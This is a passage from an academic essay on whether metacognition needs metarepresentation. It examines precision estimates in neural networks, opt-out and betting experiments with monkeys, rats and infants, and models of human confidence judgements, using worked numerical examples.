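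A learned precision counts as a separate estimate because it can stay the same when the true precision changes. This shows that the network represents reliability and does not merely have unreliable states. But it does not show whether the estimate is about the network's own representations or about the world, because an estimate of noise in the world can also be out of date. Peters and Azimi Asrari define such estimates as higher-order, so their paper gives no independent argument that precision estimates are about representations.

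### Variance errors

Variance errors are better candidates for metarepresentation than precision estimates are. Their structure is almost exactly that of Shea's example, the reward prediction error, which compares a stored expectation with a reward and adjusts the expectation. A variance error compares the squared error that a precision estimate implies with the squared error that occurs, and adjusts the estimate. Neither Shea nor Pain and Mann apply the argument to variance errors.

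On Shea's reading, a variance error of −5 means that the expected squared error was 5 too small. The signal is the same whether the network expected 4 and got 9 or expected 10 and got 15, and these cases again share an expectation that was too low. This argument works even if the precision estimate is first-order, for example if it is only about how much an object flickers. A variance error would still represent the inaccuracy of that estimate, just as a reward prediction error represents the inaccuracy of an expectation about juice. Anyone who accepts Shea's argument should therefore accept that variance errors are metarepresentations, whatever they think about precision estimates.

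The case is less clear when a variance error has a second receiver. In the circuit theory, variance errors also travel to the area above, where they help distinguish classes by their spread. The useful content there may be "this comes from the more variable class", which is about the world. If content depends on the receiver, the same signal could be a metarepresentation for the synapses that learn precision and a first-order representation for the area above.

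### Why a signal about another signal does not represent itself

Suppose the third view is right about all of these signals. A network predicts that a sound will have a loudness of 12, but its actual loudness is 14. The signals could then have the following contents.

| State | Possible content | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The loudness will be 12 | A sound |
| Prediction error | That prediction was 2 too low | The prediction |
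| Precision estimate | Signals like this one are usually out by about 1 | Incoming signals |
| Variance error | That estimate of the usual error was too low | The precision estimate |

Three of the four states are metarepresentations, but none of them represents itself. The variance error, for example, is about the precision estimate. A further level that estimated how reliable variance errors are would also be about a different state, so adding more such levels would never produce a state about itself.

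Feedback does not change this. A precision estimate affects later errors, which in turn affect the estimate, but affecting each other does not make the two signals represent each other. Even if they did, that would not make either signal represent itself, just as two colleagues who write references for each other have not written their own.

Proust draws a related distinction in *Does metacognition necessarily involve metarepresentation?* She argues that metacognition needs only "process-reflexivity", in which a system monitors its own internal feedback through quantitative cues. Metacognition does not need semantic reflexivity, in which a content refers back to the thinker or the thought. A network that estimates the reliability of its own signals is reflexive as a process, but it does not follow that any single state in it is about itself. The phrase "the system's beliefs about its own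 beliefs" obscures this difference, because "its own" refers to the system and not to the belief.

A state could represent itself by having a general content. For example, an estimate that meant "every estimate in this network is out by about 10%" would cover itself. The theories of content discussed here do not rule this out. But an ordinary precision estimate covers a particular set of signals or prediction errors that does not include the estimate itself. To show that it represented itself, one would have to find a use of the estimate whose success depended on that estimate's own accuracy, and then show that the network responded to it as such. The rule for learning precision does not provide this, because a separate signal, the variance error, checks the estimate.

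A precision estimate could matter to some theories of consciousness without representing itself. Peters and Azimi Asrari describe Higher Order State Space, a theory on which a percept becomes conscious when a monitoring mechanism judges it strong enough, and perhaps reliable enough. A precision estimate that represented a percept's reliability would supply part of what that mechanism needs, but would not satisfy Kriegel's self-representational theory.

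## Whether animals respond to more than stimuli, rewards and signal strength

The three views disagree about what an animal's states represent, but all assume that an animal that opts out does more than avoid stimuli that have brought it time-outs. Some psychologists doubt this assumption, but they often conflate two hypotheses. On the association hypothesis, the animal has learned which stimuli, delays or movements usually end in a reward, and it opts out when it meets others. On the signal-strength hypothesis, the animal's percept or memory is weak, so it has only a weak belief about the right answer, and answering seems not worth the risk. The worked example of the monkey and the box of pixels illustrated the signal-strength hypothesis.

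The two hypotheses differ most when an animal meets a new stimulus. An animal that relies on association first has to learn that the stimulus is risky, whereas one that relies on signal strength can opt out at the right time on the first trial, because a new stimulus can also produce a weak percept. Most of the experiments since 2000 test association, which Carruthers also rejects, so evidence against association is not evidence against his view. Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015), in *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, quote his and Ritchie's conclusion that conditioned responses to stimuli cannot explain the findings as a whole.

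### Conditions for evidence of metacognition

Robert Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, sets four conditions for a demonstration of metacognition:

1. The animal does something that researchers can score for accuracy or efficiency, such as a memory test.
2. Its accuracy or efficiency varies.
3. It also does something else that could reflect monitoring or regulation, such as skipping a test.
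4. Researchers check that the two behaviours are correlated, ideally by controlling what the animal knows.

Hampton says that several species meet these conditions, but that this does not show how they do so. He distinguishes private mechanisms, which use information only the animal has, from public ones, which use information others can have too. You use a private mechanism when a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, because you have to search your memory. But if a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, you can go by your general expertise, which your friend also knows about, so they could predict the answer about as well as you.

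Hampton describes three public mechanisms. An animal might respond to cues in the test, such as a long delay, or to its own behaviour, such as hesitating between two pictures. Answering might also compete with other responses, such as opting out. An animal with no idea of the answer is slow to give one, which leaves time for another response.

In a test that Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter introduced in 2001, food lies in one of several opaque tubes, and an ape can bend down and look through them before it chooses. Apes and rhesus monkeys look more often when they have not seen where the food went. Competition between reaching and looking is hard to exclude as the explanation, because an animal that knows where the food is may reach for it before it has time to look. In that case better food should make it reach sooner and look less, but Subias and colleagues report that apes looked more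 when the food was better. They caution that looking at good food may be pleasant in itself.

Hampton infers introspection only when these public mechanisms cannot explain an animal's behavior. But a private mechanism need not involve metarepresentation. Nobody else can observe the strength of a monkey's memory of a picture, but the memory may represent only the picture. An experiment could therefore rule out every public mechanism without ruling out the signal-strength hypothesis.

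### Declining a memory test in advance

According to Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, researchers came to regard an experiment that Hampton published in 2001 as the gold standard. Two rhesus monkeys learned the following task:

1. The monkey sees a clip-art image on a touch-screen and waits through a delay.
2. On two-thirds of the trials it chooses whether to take a memory test or decline it. On the other third it has to take the test.
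3. In the test, it tries to pick out the image it saw from among others. A correct choice earns a peanut and a wrong one earns nothing.
4. If it declines, it gets an ordinary food pellet, which monkeys like less than peanuts.

The monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they had to take. Hampton then varied the delay after the first image and sometimes left that image out. The monkeys declined more often after long delays, and overwhelmingly when there had been no image. They had to decide before the test appeared, so neither hesitation over the answers nor competition between answering and declining could easily explain the choice. The images changed every day, which rules out a learned dislike of particular images.

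Crystal and Foote reply that a fading memory trace would produce the same results. Suppose the trace starts at a strength of 1 and halves every 50 seconds, while the tendency to decline stays at 0.3. After 25 seconds the trace is at 0.71, so the monkey takes the test. After 100 seconds it has fallen to 0.25, so the monkey declines. If there was no image, the latest trace is left over from the previous trial and is weaker still.

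Crystal and Foote call this a low-level explanation and discuss it alongside associative ones. But in this model, only the tendency to decline tests comes from past rewards, and everything else depends on the strength of a memory. Crystal and Foote are therefore defending the signal-strength hypothesis, and Hampton's results are still strong evidence against an explanation based on associations with particular stimuli.

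An earlier experiment can help show whether animals decline a test because their memory is weak or because they estimate that they will probably be wrong. In 1998 J. David Smith and others showed monkeys lists of four random polygons, drawn from a set of 101, and then asked whether another polygon had been on the list. The monkeys remembered the first and last items best and declined more tests of the middle ones. They also declined often when the polygon had not been on the list. This made sense for one monkey, Abel, who did badly on those trials, but the other, Baker, declined even though he did well on them. Baker would do this if he declined whenever he found no strong memory of the polygon. If he had estimated his chance of being right, he should have answered. Hampton suggests that Baker may instead have been slow on these trials and declined because of the delay. Results from one monkey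 are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Other experiments intervene on memory directly. Subias and colleagues describe one in which magnetic pulses disrupted a monkey's memory, and the monkey still declined appropriately although nothing on the screen had changed. Hampton (2019) concludes that some metacognition in monkeys appears to rest on introspection of private mental states. That is reasonable if "introspection" covers any use of a private signal, but it doesn't follow that the monkeys represent the signal as well as use it.

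Researchers have recently studied which memory signals the monkeys use. A monkey can keep an image in working memory throughout the delay, but an image feels familiar only when it appears again. A decision made before the test therefore cannot depend on familiarity with the test image. Subias and colleagues report an experiment in which monkeys did worse when they had to judge their memory before the test than when they could see the test. Nasrini, Dove-VanWormer and Hampton (2025), in *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*, compare judgements made before the test with judgements made while it is visible, for both familiarity and working memory. If a monkey declined more than 70% of the tests in a session, they made it touch the screen more times after declining. The overall rate of declining therefore depends partly on the effort it requires,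 so the differences between kinds of trial are more informative.

### Scrambled feedback and unfamiliar tasks

An animal can learn to avoid a stimulus only if it can connect the stimulus with what followed. In 2006, Smith and others made this difficult by giving monkeys feedback only after every fourth trial of a task in which they judged whether boxes of pixels were sparse or dense. All the rewards came first, then all the time-outs. *Studies of Primate Metacognition are Relevant to Determining What Form Introspection Could Take*, by Englund and Beran, gives the example of a monkey that is right on the first and fourth trials, wrong on the second and opts out of the third. It receives two pellets and then a time-out, so it can't tell from the feedback which answer was wrong.

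One of the monkeys still opted out most often near the boundary between sparse and dense, though not exactly where its answers were worst. The scale had 41 densities, with the true boundary at about 21. The monkey was equally likely to answer "sparse" or "dense" at about 16, and it opted out most at even sparser densities. It declined some boxes it classified well and answered others it classified badly. Englund and Beran argue that a mistaken sense of difficulty could produce this mismatch, but that reward history could not.

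The mismatch is also hard to explain with a simple signal-strength model, which predicts the most opt-outs where the two answers are equally attractive. Crystal and Foote concede that their preferred model needs an extra bias parameter to put the peak in opt-outs in the right place. They reply, fairly, that the effect is small and comes from one animal. Anyone who proposes that the monkey misjudges difficulty also has to explain why it errs in this direction.

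Transfer to a new task is another test of association. In 2007 Nate Kornell and others reported that two rhesus monkeys had learned to bet on their answers to perceptual problems. After answering but before any feedback, a monkey chose between a high-risk symbol, which won or lost several tokens, and a low-risk one, which always brought a small gain. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole* describes the memory task the monkeys did next, in which they saw six pictures in turn and had to pick out one of the six from a display of nine. From the start of this task, they bet more on correct answers than on incorrect ones.

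Hampton points out that the monkeys could have based their bets on how quickly they answered. They answered more slowly when they were wrong and when they made small bets, so the rule "bet low after a slow answer" would work in both tasks. A later finding weakens this explanation for at least some monkeys. Subias and colleagues report that monkeys in one experiment used their reaction times to judge their performance only when researchers had disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex.

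*Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* (Couchman, Coutinho and others, 2010) combined both precautions. People and monkeys switched between kinds of task, and after each block of trials they received summary feedback in a rearranged order. Both species still declined the hardest trials. The table shows whether Hampton thought each public mechanism could explain some of the main experiments.

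| Experiment | Cues in the test | The animal's own behaviour | Competing responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin judging tones | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys tested on a list | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys looking into tubes | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Monkeys declining a memory test in advance | Ruled out | Unlikely | Ruled out |
| Monkeys betting after an answer | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |

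No single public mechanism explains all of these results, so anyone defending an associative account has to use different mechanisms for different experiments. A weak percept or memory could explain every result.

### How simple learning models reproduce the results

Several psychologists have built models to show that ordinary learning is enough to explain the animals' behaviour. The model in *Metacognition in animals: How do we know that they know?* (Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti, 2009) assumes only that perception is noisy and that the animal chooses whichever response brings more reward for the stimulus it seems to perceive.

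This case closely resembles the worked example, in which the monkey's belief about the box made pressing "dense" worth 0.08 after a percept of 0.1. An animal with no such belief could learn the same value by trying "dense" many times after similar percepts, because it would earn 0.08 on average. After enough training, an animal that associates rewards with a noisy *percept* would make the same choices as one that uses a first-order degree of belief. Their choices would differ only when they had to act before learning these values.

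Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals*, applied a simple learning model to the experiment with rearranged feedback. In models of this kind, a reward strengthens the response that led to it, and some of this strengthening spreads to similar stimuli. A monkey that learns "sparse" and "dense" from immediate feedback on easy boxes will therefore have weaker tendencies to give either answer for boxes of intermediate density. A modest tendency to opt out can be stronger than both, even if the monkey never learns the outcome of any particular hard trial. Crystal notes that the model also reproduces the main results of Hampton's experiment and of his own with rats.

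Crystal and Foote make a similar argument against transfer tests. A monkey's dislike of the old stimuli doesn't carry over to a new discrimination, but a general tendency to opt out may. If the monkey has already practised the new discrimination, this tendency will again be stronger than either answer on the hard trials. If it hasn't, both answers will be weak on every trial, and the model predicts that the monkey will opt out of easy and hard trials alike. Selective opting out in a wholly new task would therefore be good evidence against the model.

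They also doubt that opt-out responses are ever unrewarded. In one experiment on numbers, a correct answer earned a pellet, an error led to a 20-second time-out and opting out led to neither. Suppose an animal is 90% accurate on easy trials, which take 5 seconds each. Including time-outs, it earns about 1.3 pellets every 10 seconds on these trials. If it opts out of a trial on which it would be guessing between two answers, it gives up half a pellet on average but avoids an average of 10 seconds of time-out, during which it could earn more than that on easy trials. Opting out therefore gets the animal more food overall, even though it never produces food directly.

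Smith, Zakrzewski and Church say that editors and reviewers have recommended rejecting papers because an associative model fitted the data. They object to this practice and show that a good fit proves little. In their example, a macaque called Murph classified pixel boxes of 60 densities over about 3,000 trials. Their associative model was similar to the one that Smith and others published in 2008, and it gave opting out a constant strength of 0.108. With one more parameter, for the exponential decline of the other two responses, it predicted the 180 response proportions with an average error of less than 0.02.

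In an alternative to the associative model, the monkey monitors its uncertainty. It places two criteria on the density scale and opts out when a box seems to fall between them. This model also has two parameters, and it can be equivalent to the associative one. If the strength of each answer starts at 1 at its own end of the scale and declines at the fitted rate of 0.101 per level, it falls to 0.108 after about 22 levels. The associative monkey then opts out of any box whose density appears to be between about 23 and 38. A monkey monitoring its uncertainty with criteria at 23 and 38 would make the same choice every time, so no response curve could distinguish the two models.

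Smith, Zakrzewski and Church call the second model metacognitive, but its two criteria are points on a scale of pixel density. A monkey using them would need to represent how dense the box seems, but not its own uncertainty. The equivalence weakens the case for association but is not evidence of metarepresentation.

The associative models do less well with bets that come after an answer. The symbols for high and low risk look the same on every trial, so an animal with fixed tendencies towards them would bet the same way whether it was right or wrong. To reproduce the results, a model has to let the bet depend on something that varies between trials, such as the speed of the answer or the strength of the percept. A model that uses speed is still associative, but one that uses the strength of the percept is a signal-strength model. In 2014, Smith and others called the associative descriptions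 failures. Crystal replies that the details of these models matter less than whether some model without metacognition can produce the data, and he asks for equally explicit models of metacognition to compare them with.

### Rats that decline, listen again or wait

In 2007 Foote and Crystal adapted Hampton's experiment for three rats. A rat heard a noise lasting 2 to 8 seconds and had to judge whether it was short or long. Before the levers appeared, the rat could poke its nose into one opening to take the test. On two-thirds of the trials, it could instead poke its nose into a second opening to decline. A correct answer earned six pellets, a wrong one earned nothing and declining earned three. The rats declined more often when the noise was intermediate in length. On hard trials, they were also more accurate when they had chosen to take the test than when they had to take it.

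The reward sizes make these results difficult to interpret. A rat that guesses between two levers is right half the time, so at six pellets per correct answer it gets three on average, the same as for declining. A rat that is 60% accurate gets an average of 3.6 by answering. A rat therefore gains food by declining only if its accuracy falls below chance. It might still decline because it dislikes risk, or because six pellets are worth less than twice as much to it as three. The rats' choices therefore depended on their attitudes to reward as well as on their uncertainty.

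Crystal himself came to doubt the evidence. He had planned to test whether the rats would transfer the response to new stimuli, but the 2008 model changed his mind about what such results could show. He recommends that researchers first assume an animal has memory, executive control and associative learning, and then ask whether adding metacognition explains anything more.

In a doctoral thesis by Foote (2010), rats sometimes chose to hear a noise again before classifying it and were sometimes forced to. When the noise was hard to classify, they were more accurate after a forced repetition than after a chosen one. Foote argues that metacognition, unlike the alternative explanations, predicts this result, because rats choose to repeat a noise when they know they are doing badly.

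Signal strength also predicts that a rat will do worse after a repetition it chose than after one it was given, provided that it combines what it hears on both occasions. Suppose the true value is one unit on the long side of the boundary and each percept has noise with a variance of 1. A rat that hears every noise twice and adds its two percepts will be right 92% of the time. If it asks for a repetition only when its first percept is almost exactly on the boundary, that percept is uninformative, so the rat has to rely on the second and will be right only 84% of the time.

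In 2008 Adam Kepecs and others recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, while rats classified mixtures of two odours. The rats chose a side based on which odour was stronger, then waited for water. Many of the neurons fired at different rates for correct and wrong choices before the rat had any feedback, even when the mixture was the same. In a version with a longer delay, rats were more willing to wait after a correct choice than after a wrong one.

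Association with the odours does not easily explain this. A rat that has learned that a certain mixture brings water 84% of the time should wait equally long whenever it smells that mixture. But a simple comparison with a boundary at zero predicts the difference in waiting time. Let *s* be the mixture's true position and let the percept *x* be *s* plus noise with a variance of 1. The rat goes right if *x* is above zero and left if it is below, and waits longer the further *x* is from zero.

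If *s* is 1, "right" is the correct choice and most percepts are well above zero. The rat goes left only when noise has pushed the percept past the boundary, and it seldom pushes it far past. Percepts on correct trials therefore lie further from the boundary on average:

| True position *s* | Average distance of *x* from the boundary when correct | Average distance when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.64 |
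| 1 | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2.06 | 0.37 |

Another, less obvious prediction from the table is that easier mixtures should make rats more willing to wait after correct choices but less willing after wrong ones. Kepecs and others found that this sort of model closely matched the neurons' firing, and concluded that the brain can compute confidence with fairly simple operations.

The calculation does not represent the rat's choice or its percept. The distance from the boundary could directly set how strongly the rat expects water at the port where it is waiting. So although the experiment is strong evidence against an explanation based on association with the odours themselves, signal strength predicts its results in detail. Proust could still say that the rat is monitoring its perception, because the signal indicates how well the perception has gone, while Carruthers could say that the rat is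 estimating the chance of water.

### Infants who persist and infants who ask

Louise Goupil and Sid Kouider found a similar pattern in babies too young to report their doubts. In *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants* (2016), infants persisted longer with a choice when it was correct than when it was wrong. The study tested infants of 12 and 18 months and also measured electrical brain activity. Wrong choices produced a signal like one that follows adults' errors.

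The calculation for the rats also applies to the infants' persistence. An infant who has a strong memory of where a toy is will usually choose the right place and keep searching there. One who chooses wrongly is more likely to have a weak memory and give up sooner. The brain signal is harder to explain this way, because it seems to mark an error rather than low confidence. But the brain may go on processing evidence after the infant has chosen, and a conflict between the choice and the later evidence could produce such a signal. The signal might then represent the first judgement as mistaken, as on Shea's account of error signals, or it might indicate only that the other option is now better, as on a first-order account.

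In a second 2016 study, Goupil, Kouider and Margaux Romand-Monnier let 20-month-olds ask a parent for help finding a hidden toy. The infants used this option strategically and avoided some mistakes. Asking for help looks more like a report of ignorance than waiting does, and no animal in these experiments did anything quite like it. Still, an infant could ask because it wants an answer to the question of where the toy is. That question is the content of Carruthers and Williams's questioning attitude, which would explain why the infant turns to someone who might know. Showing that the infant represents its own ignorance would require evidence that it was trying to tell the parent about its state of mind as well as to get the toy.

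### Changing the stakes

In most experiments the rewards stay the same throughout, which gives an animal time to settle into a fixed habit. In *Cashing out* (2014), by Zakrzewski, Perdue and colleagues, the stakes changed from trial to trial. A rhesus monkey earned a token for each pixel box it classified correctly, but got food only when it chose to cash out its tokens. If it made an error first, it lost them all. It could see the current box when it decided whether to classify or cash out.

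Suppose the monkey has *n* tokens, thinks that it has a probability *p* of being right and plans to cash out after one more answer. Cashing out now is worth *n*. Answering first is worth *p*(*n* + 1), so it should answer only if

*p* > *n* / (*n* + 1).

A monkey with one token should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, but the threshold rises to 80% with four tokens and 90% with nine. As this rule predicts, the monkeys cashed out for a wider range of difficult boxes when they had more tokens.

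A fixed dislike of certain boxes cannot explain this, because the same box led to different choices. A monkey might have learned a separate response for each combination of box and number of tokens, but there were many combinations. Englund and Beran describe the monkeys as monitoring both their confidence and the stakes. However, the calculation requires only a probability and a number of tokens, and the probability may be about the box rather than the monkey's confidence. As in the worked example, higher stakes can change the choice without weakening the belief.

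Capuchins show why attitudes to risk matter. Michael Beran and others reported in 2009 that capuchins seldom opted out of a pixel task, even when errors brought penalties. The same monkeys readily learned to classify boxes in the middle of the range as "intermediate". If the macaques' opt-out response only marked a third category of box, capuchins should have been able to use it too. The contrast suggests that macaques do something different when they opt out, although it doesn't show what.

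Capuchins may be willing to guess when they have a 50% chance of being right. In *What are my chances* (2014), monkeys looked for the largest of six stimuli, so a guess would succeed only a sixth of the time. Most of the capuchins now opted out on some trials, though less often than the rhesus monkeys. In 2016 Beran and others compared two-choice and six-choice tasks directly and found that capuchins opted out more when they had six choices.

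If a correct answer earns 1 and an error earns −1, guessing between two options earns 0 on average and guessing among six earns about −0.67. A capuchin that slightly disliked opting out would therefore guess when there were two options and opt out when there were six, with no change in its ability to monitor itself. These results fit Carruthers's appeal to risk well. They are also a reason not to treat a species' failure to opt out as a failure of metacognition.

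### When confidence and accuracy come apart

Englund and Beran find some of the best evidence for introspection in an experiment on self-control. Chimpanzees could take food at any time, but more would arrive as long as they waited. Three of the four played with toys more when the food was within reach than when the experimenters controlled the wait. Englund and Beran suggest that the chimpanzees knew they were likely to give in and distracted themselves. The experimenters matched the amount and timing of the food in both conditions, so its mere presence cannot explain the difference. But food within reach may be more tempting, and a chimpanzee might play with a toy because playing makes the temptation less unpleasant, without judging that it is likely to give in.

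Some experiments challenge the signal-strength hypothesis more directly by changing monkeys' confidence without changing their accuracy. If a monkey's answers and its bets both depend on the strength of one signal, it should be difficult to alter one without altering the other. Subias and colleagues describe several experiments in which researchers disrupted parts of the monkeys' frontal cortex. The monkeys remembered or perceived as well as before, but their bets or judgements of confidence followed their accuracy less closely.

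These experiments show that judging an answer involves a process that giving the answer does not, but they don't show that this process represents the monkey's memory. To bet sensibly, a monkey must track how likely its answer is to be rewarded and compare this with the value of the safe option. Disrupting that comparison would impair the bets but not the answers. Carruthers's account already includes such a step, in which the animal appraises an action before it chooses.

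Monkeys can also have illusions of confidence. In an experiment by Stephen Ferrigno and others, rhesus monkeys matched pictures from memory and then bet on their answers. The pictures' contrast affected how much confidence the monkeys showed but not their accuracy. Proust's theory would predict this if high contrast makes processing feel easy. Subias and colleagues take such illusions as a sign that a monkey can know something yet behave as if it did not.

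A wrong precision estimate would have the same effect. In the worked example, the monkey's answer depends only on whether its percept is above or below zero, but the strength of its belief also depends on the estimated precision. Suppose the true precision is 1 for both a clear picture and a faint one, but the monkey estimates it as 4 for the clear picture and 0.25 for the faint one. When the true value is one unit from the boundary, the monkey will be right on 84% of forced trials with either picture, but it will opt out of 6% of trials with the clear picture and 24% with the faint one.

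The illusion therefore suggests that the monkey has an estimate of reliability separate from the signal. The monkey's bets would be the same whether this estimate was about the pictures or its own memory.

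## From a precision estimate to a judgement of confidence

A wrong estimate of reliability can make a monkey too confident in an answer or not confident enough, but the estimate itself is not a judgement about any particular answer. The three views differ on what such an estimate represents and on whether a system that uses one is already judging itself. The second question is easier to answer once we distinguish two quantities that are both called "uncertainty".

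### Precision and confidence

Precision belongs to a signal or an estimate, while confidence belongs to a decision. In the example of the monkey and the pixel boxes, where a percept *x* above zero leads to the answer "dense", the monkey's confidence depends on the precision π of the percept and also on how far the percept is from the boundary:

confidence = Φ(|*x*| × √π).

| Percept *x* | Precision π | Confidence in the answer |
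|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 84% |
| 1 | 1 | 84% |

A precision estimate does not determine a level of confidence by itself, because confidence also depends on how far the percept falls from the boundary. The monkey can only guess when a very precise percept falls on the boundary, but a much less precise one can justify 84% confidence if it falls far enough away.

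In *Confidence phenotypes*, Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld (2026) draw a similar distinction for people who learn from rewards. "Value confidence" is certainty about how much an option pays on average, and "decision confidence" is certainty of having chosen the better option. People saw a series of rewards, estimated the average and rated their certainty. Their ratings followed the precision of an ideal Bayesian estimate. The ratings fell when the rewards were more variable, which a simple count of rewards could not explain.

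In three datasets totalling 89 people, the probability of being correct predicted people's confidence in their decisions well after correct choices but underestimated it after errors. For 65 of the 89, a model fitted better when it added a little of their overall certainty about the two values. This addition can mislead, because someone who knows exactly what two options pay, and that they pay the same, has very precise estimates but only a 50% chance of picking the "better" one.

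The preprint's reviewers doubt part of this because Comay and colleagues did not directly compare the two kinds of confidence in the same people and task. Both the probability of being correct and the certainty about values also change as people learn, so the extra term might reflect progress through the task. This objection affects the explanation of people's ratings, but not the distinction between the two quantities.

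As with the monkeys' illusions of confidence, raising a person's estimate of precision should raise their confidence without changing their answers. In *Expectations About Precision Bias Metacognition and Awareness*, Olawole-Scott and Yon (2023) tested this with 34 people, who judged whether clouds of dots were moving left or right and marked each answer as confident or a guess. A cloud's colour indicated how strong the motion would probably be. For some people, 52% of the dots in a blue cloud moved together, but only 4% in a green one. Nobody told the participants about this link. After 160 training trials, half of the next 400 trials had motion of the same medium strength, whatever the colour.

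On these medium trials, people were confident 71% of the time when the colour suggested strong motion and 64% of the time when it suggested weak motion. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions. In a second experiment, with 34 new people and a weaker medium cloud, the confidence rates were 46% and 42%.

People might have learned only that they tend to do well on blue trials. A third experiment addressed this by having 62 people rate how clear the medium clouds looked, without judging which way they moved. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.60 when people expected strong motion and 0.58 when they expected weak motion. The difference is small, but an expectation of being correct does not easily explain it, because people gave no answer that could be right or wrong. That explanation isn't fully ruled out, since the same people had learned the colours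 while judging direction on other trials.

The experimenters use "precision" to mean the share of dots moving together, which is the strength of a signal rather than the inverse of its variance, although both affect how hard the judgement is. An expectation that blue clouds move clearly seems to be about clouds. The experiments are good evidence that expected reliability affects confidence and awareness, and a first-order account can accept all of that evidence.

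### Confidence from the decision or from a separate readout

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-evaluation of decision-making*, compare three ways that a system with a percept and a precision can work out its confidence. In each, the stimulus has a true value of 1 or −1, which could stand for a dense box and a sparse one. The system receives a decision signal, the true value plus normally distributed noise, and answers "dense" if the signal is above zero.

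In the simplest model, the signal that made the decision also supplies the confidence. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the two boxes are equally common, the probability that the answer is correct is

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|*x*|)).

A decision signal of 0.4 gives 69%, and a signal close to zero gives about 50%. No signal gives less, because any signal that made "sparse" more probable would have produced the answer "sparse". This system can treat its answer as a guess, but never as a probable mistake. (The limit holds only if the system picks the likelier answer. If "dense" paid ten times as much, it might press "dense" while expecting to be wrong.)

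In the second model, evidence can also arrive after the choice. Suppose the system answers "dense" on a signal of 0.4 and then receives another of −1.2, with independent noise. The two signals add up to −0.8, and the probability that the box is dense falls to 17%. The system now has good reason to change its answer, but only because it has received new evidence.

Fleming and Daw's third model, which they call second-order computation, has a separate readout. Two signals are present when the system decides. The decision uses the first, while the readout has access only to the second and the answer. The noise in the two signals is correlated, as it would be if both came from the same image but passed through different neurons. The readout uses the second signal, the answer and information about the noise to calculate how likely the answer is to be correct. The table gives the results after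 the answer "dense" if each signal has a variance of 1 and the correlation is 0.6.

| Second signal | Chance of "dense" from this signal alone | Confidence once the answer is included |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 11% |
| −1 | 12% | 34% |
| 0 | 50% | 69% |
| 1 | 88% | 92% |

The answer raises the probability in every row because it is evidence about the first signal, which the readout cannot access directly. Even so, when the second signal is −1, the chance that the answer was correct is only 34%. The system can therefore detect a probable error without receiving any new evidence after its choice. With these settings, it answers correctly 84% of the time, and its confidence is below 50% for about 30% of its errors and 3% of its correct answers.

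This ability depends on the two signals being partly independent. If they were identical, the third model would be equivalent to the first and could never detect a mistake. Closer agreement between the decision and the readout can therefore make self-evaluation worse.

Finding out which model describes people or animals is harder. Fleming and Daw show that all three predict confidence that rises with stimulus strength after correct choices and falls with it after errors, as in the rats that waited for water. People quickly notice many of their own slips in simple tasks, which counts against the first model. An electrical signal that accompanies such errors appears at about the time of the response, leaving little time for new evidence to arrive.

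A more specific test is to vary whether people answer before or after they rate their confidence. If people use their own answers as evidence, their confidence should separate correct answers from errors better when they answer first. Marta Siedlecka and others found this in 2016, when they asked people whether a word solved an anagram they had studied. But if confidence comes from a separate readout, it should also be lower on average after a choice, and they found no significant difference in average confidence. Making a choice might also change how people process the evidence. Fleming and Daw propose only that a separate readout underlies some judgements of confidence.

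An animal in an opt-out task needs less than this. It has not yet given an answer for a readout to evaluate, and the simplest model allows it to decline whenever its confidence is below a threshold such as 60%. Concluding after answering that the answer was probably wrong is a different ability.

### Opting out and reporting confidence

If opting out and reporting confidence depend on the same ability, we might expect people who are good at one to be good at the other. Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading*, tested this with 21 autistic adults and 22 neurotypical adults of similar age and IQ. They chose autistic participants because many autistic people have difficulty with mindreading, the ability to work out what others think and feel. Carruthers, one of the researchers, holds that people use this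 same ability to judge their own minds.

In the opt-out task, people chose the longer of two lines or the patch with more dots. A correct answer earned 10p, a wrong one cost 10p, and clicking a red arrow skipped the trial at no cost. In the confidence task, they had to choose and then answer "yes" or "no" to the question "Are you confident?" They won or lost 10p as before if they said "yes", and nothing if they said "no". Each task had 60 trials. Everyone did the opt-out task first, so that the questions about confidence would not suggest a strategy for it.

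Both groups opted out of harder trials than they answered. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they did this, but the autistic adults' confidence reports were less accurate, by 0.67 standard deviations. Scores on mindreading tests predicted 14% of the variation in the accuracy of confidence reports and less than 1% of the variation in opting out. The correlation between opt-out and confidence scores was 0.12, which was not significant.

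Nicholson and colleagues conclude that opting out doesn't require metarepresentation. This fits Carruthers's account, and they had predicted the pattern, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks.

The sample was small. With 43 people, a correlation of 0.12 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to 0.41, so a moderate relation is still possible. Participants also skipped few trials. Autistic people answered 94% of the trials and skipped about four on average, while neurotypical people answered 87% and skipped about eight. Scores based on so few trials are unreliable, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. If both scores had a reliability of 0.3, on a scale where 1 means no measurement error, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

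The payments add a further problem. If a person's chance of being correct is *p*, answering is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) pence on average, which is positive whenever *p* is above 50%. Someone who always picked the likelier answer and wanted only to maximise their winnings would therefore never gain by skipping. Yet Nicholson and colleagues gave people who never skipped an adaptiveness score of zero, so the score may partly measure dislike of losing money.

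The two tasks also differed in timing, because people skipped a trial instead of answering but reported confidence after answering. On Fleming and Daw's account, only judgements made after answering can use the answer as evidence, so we would expect the scores to differ somewhat even if both tasks involved self-evaluation.

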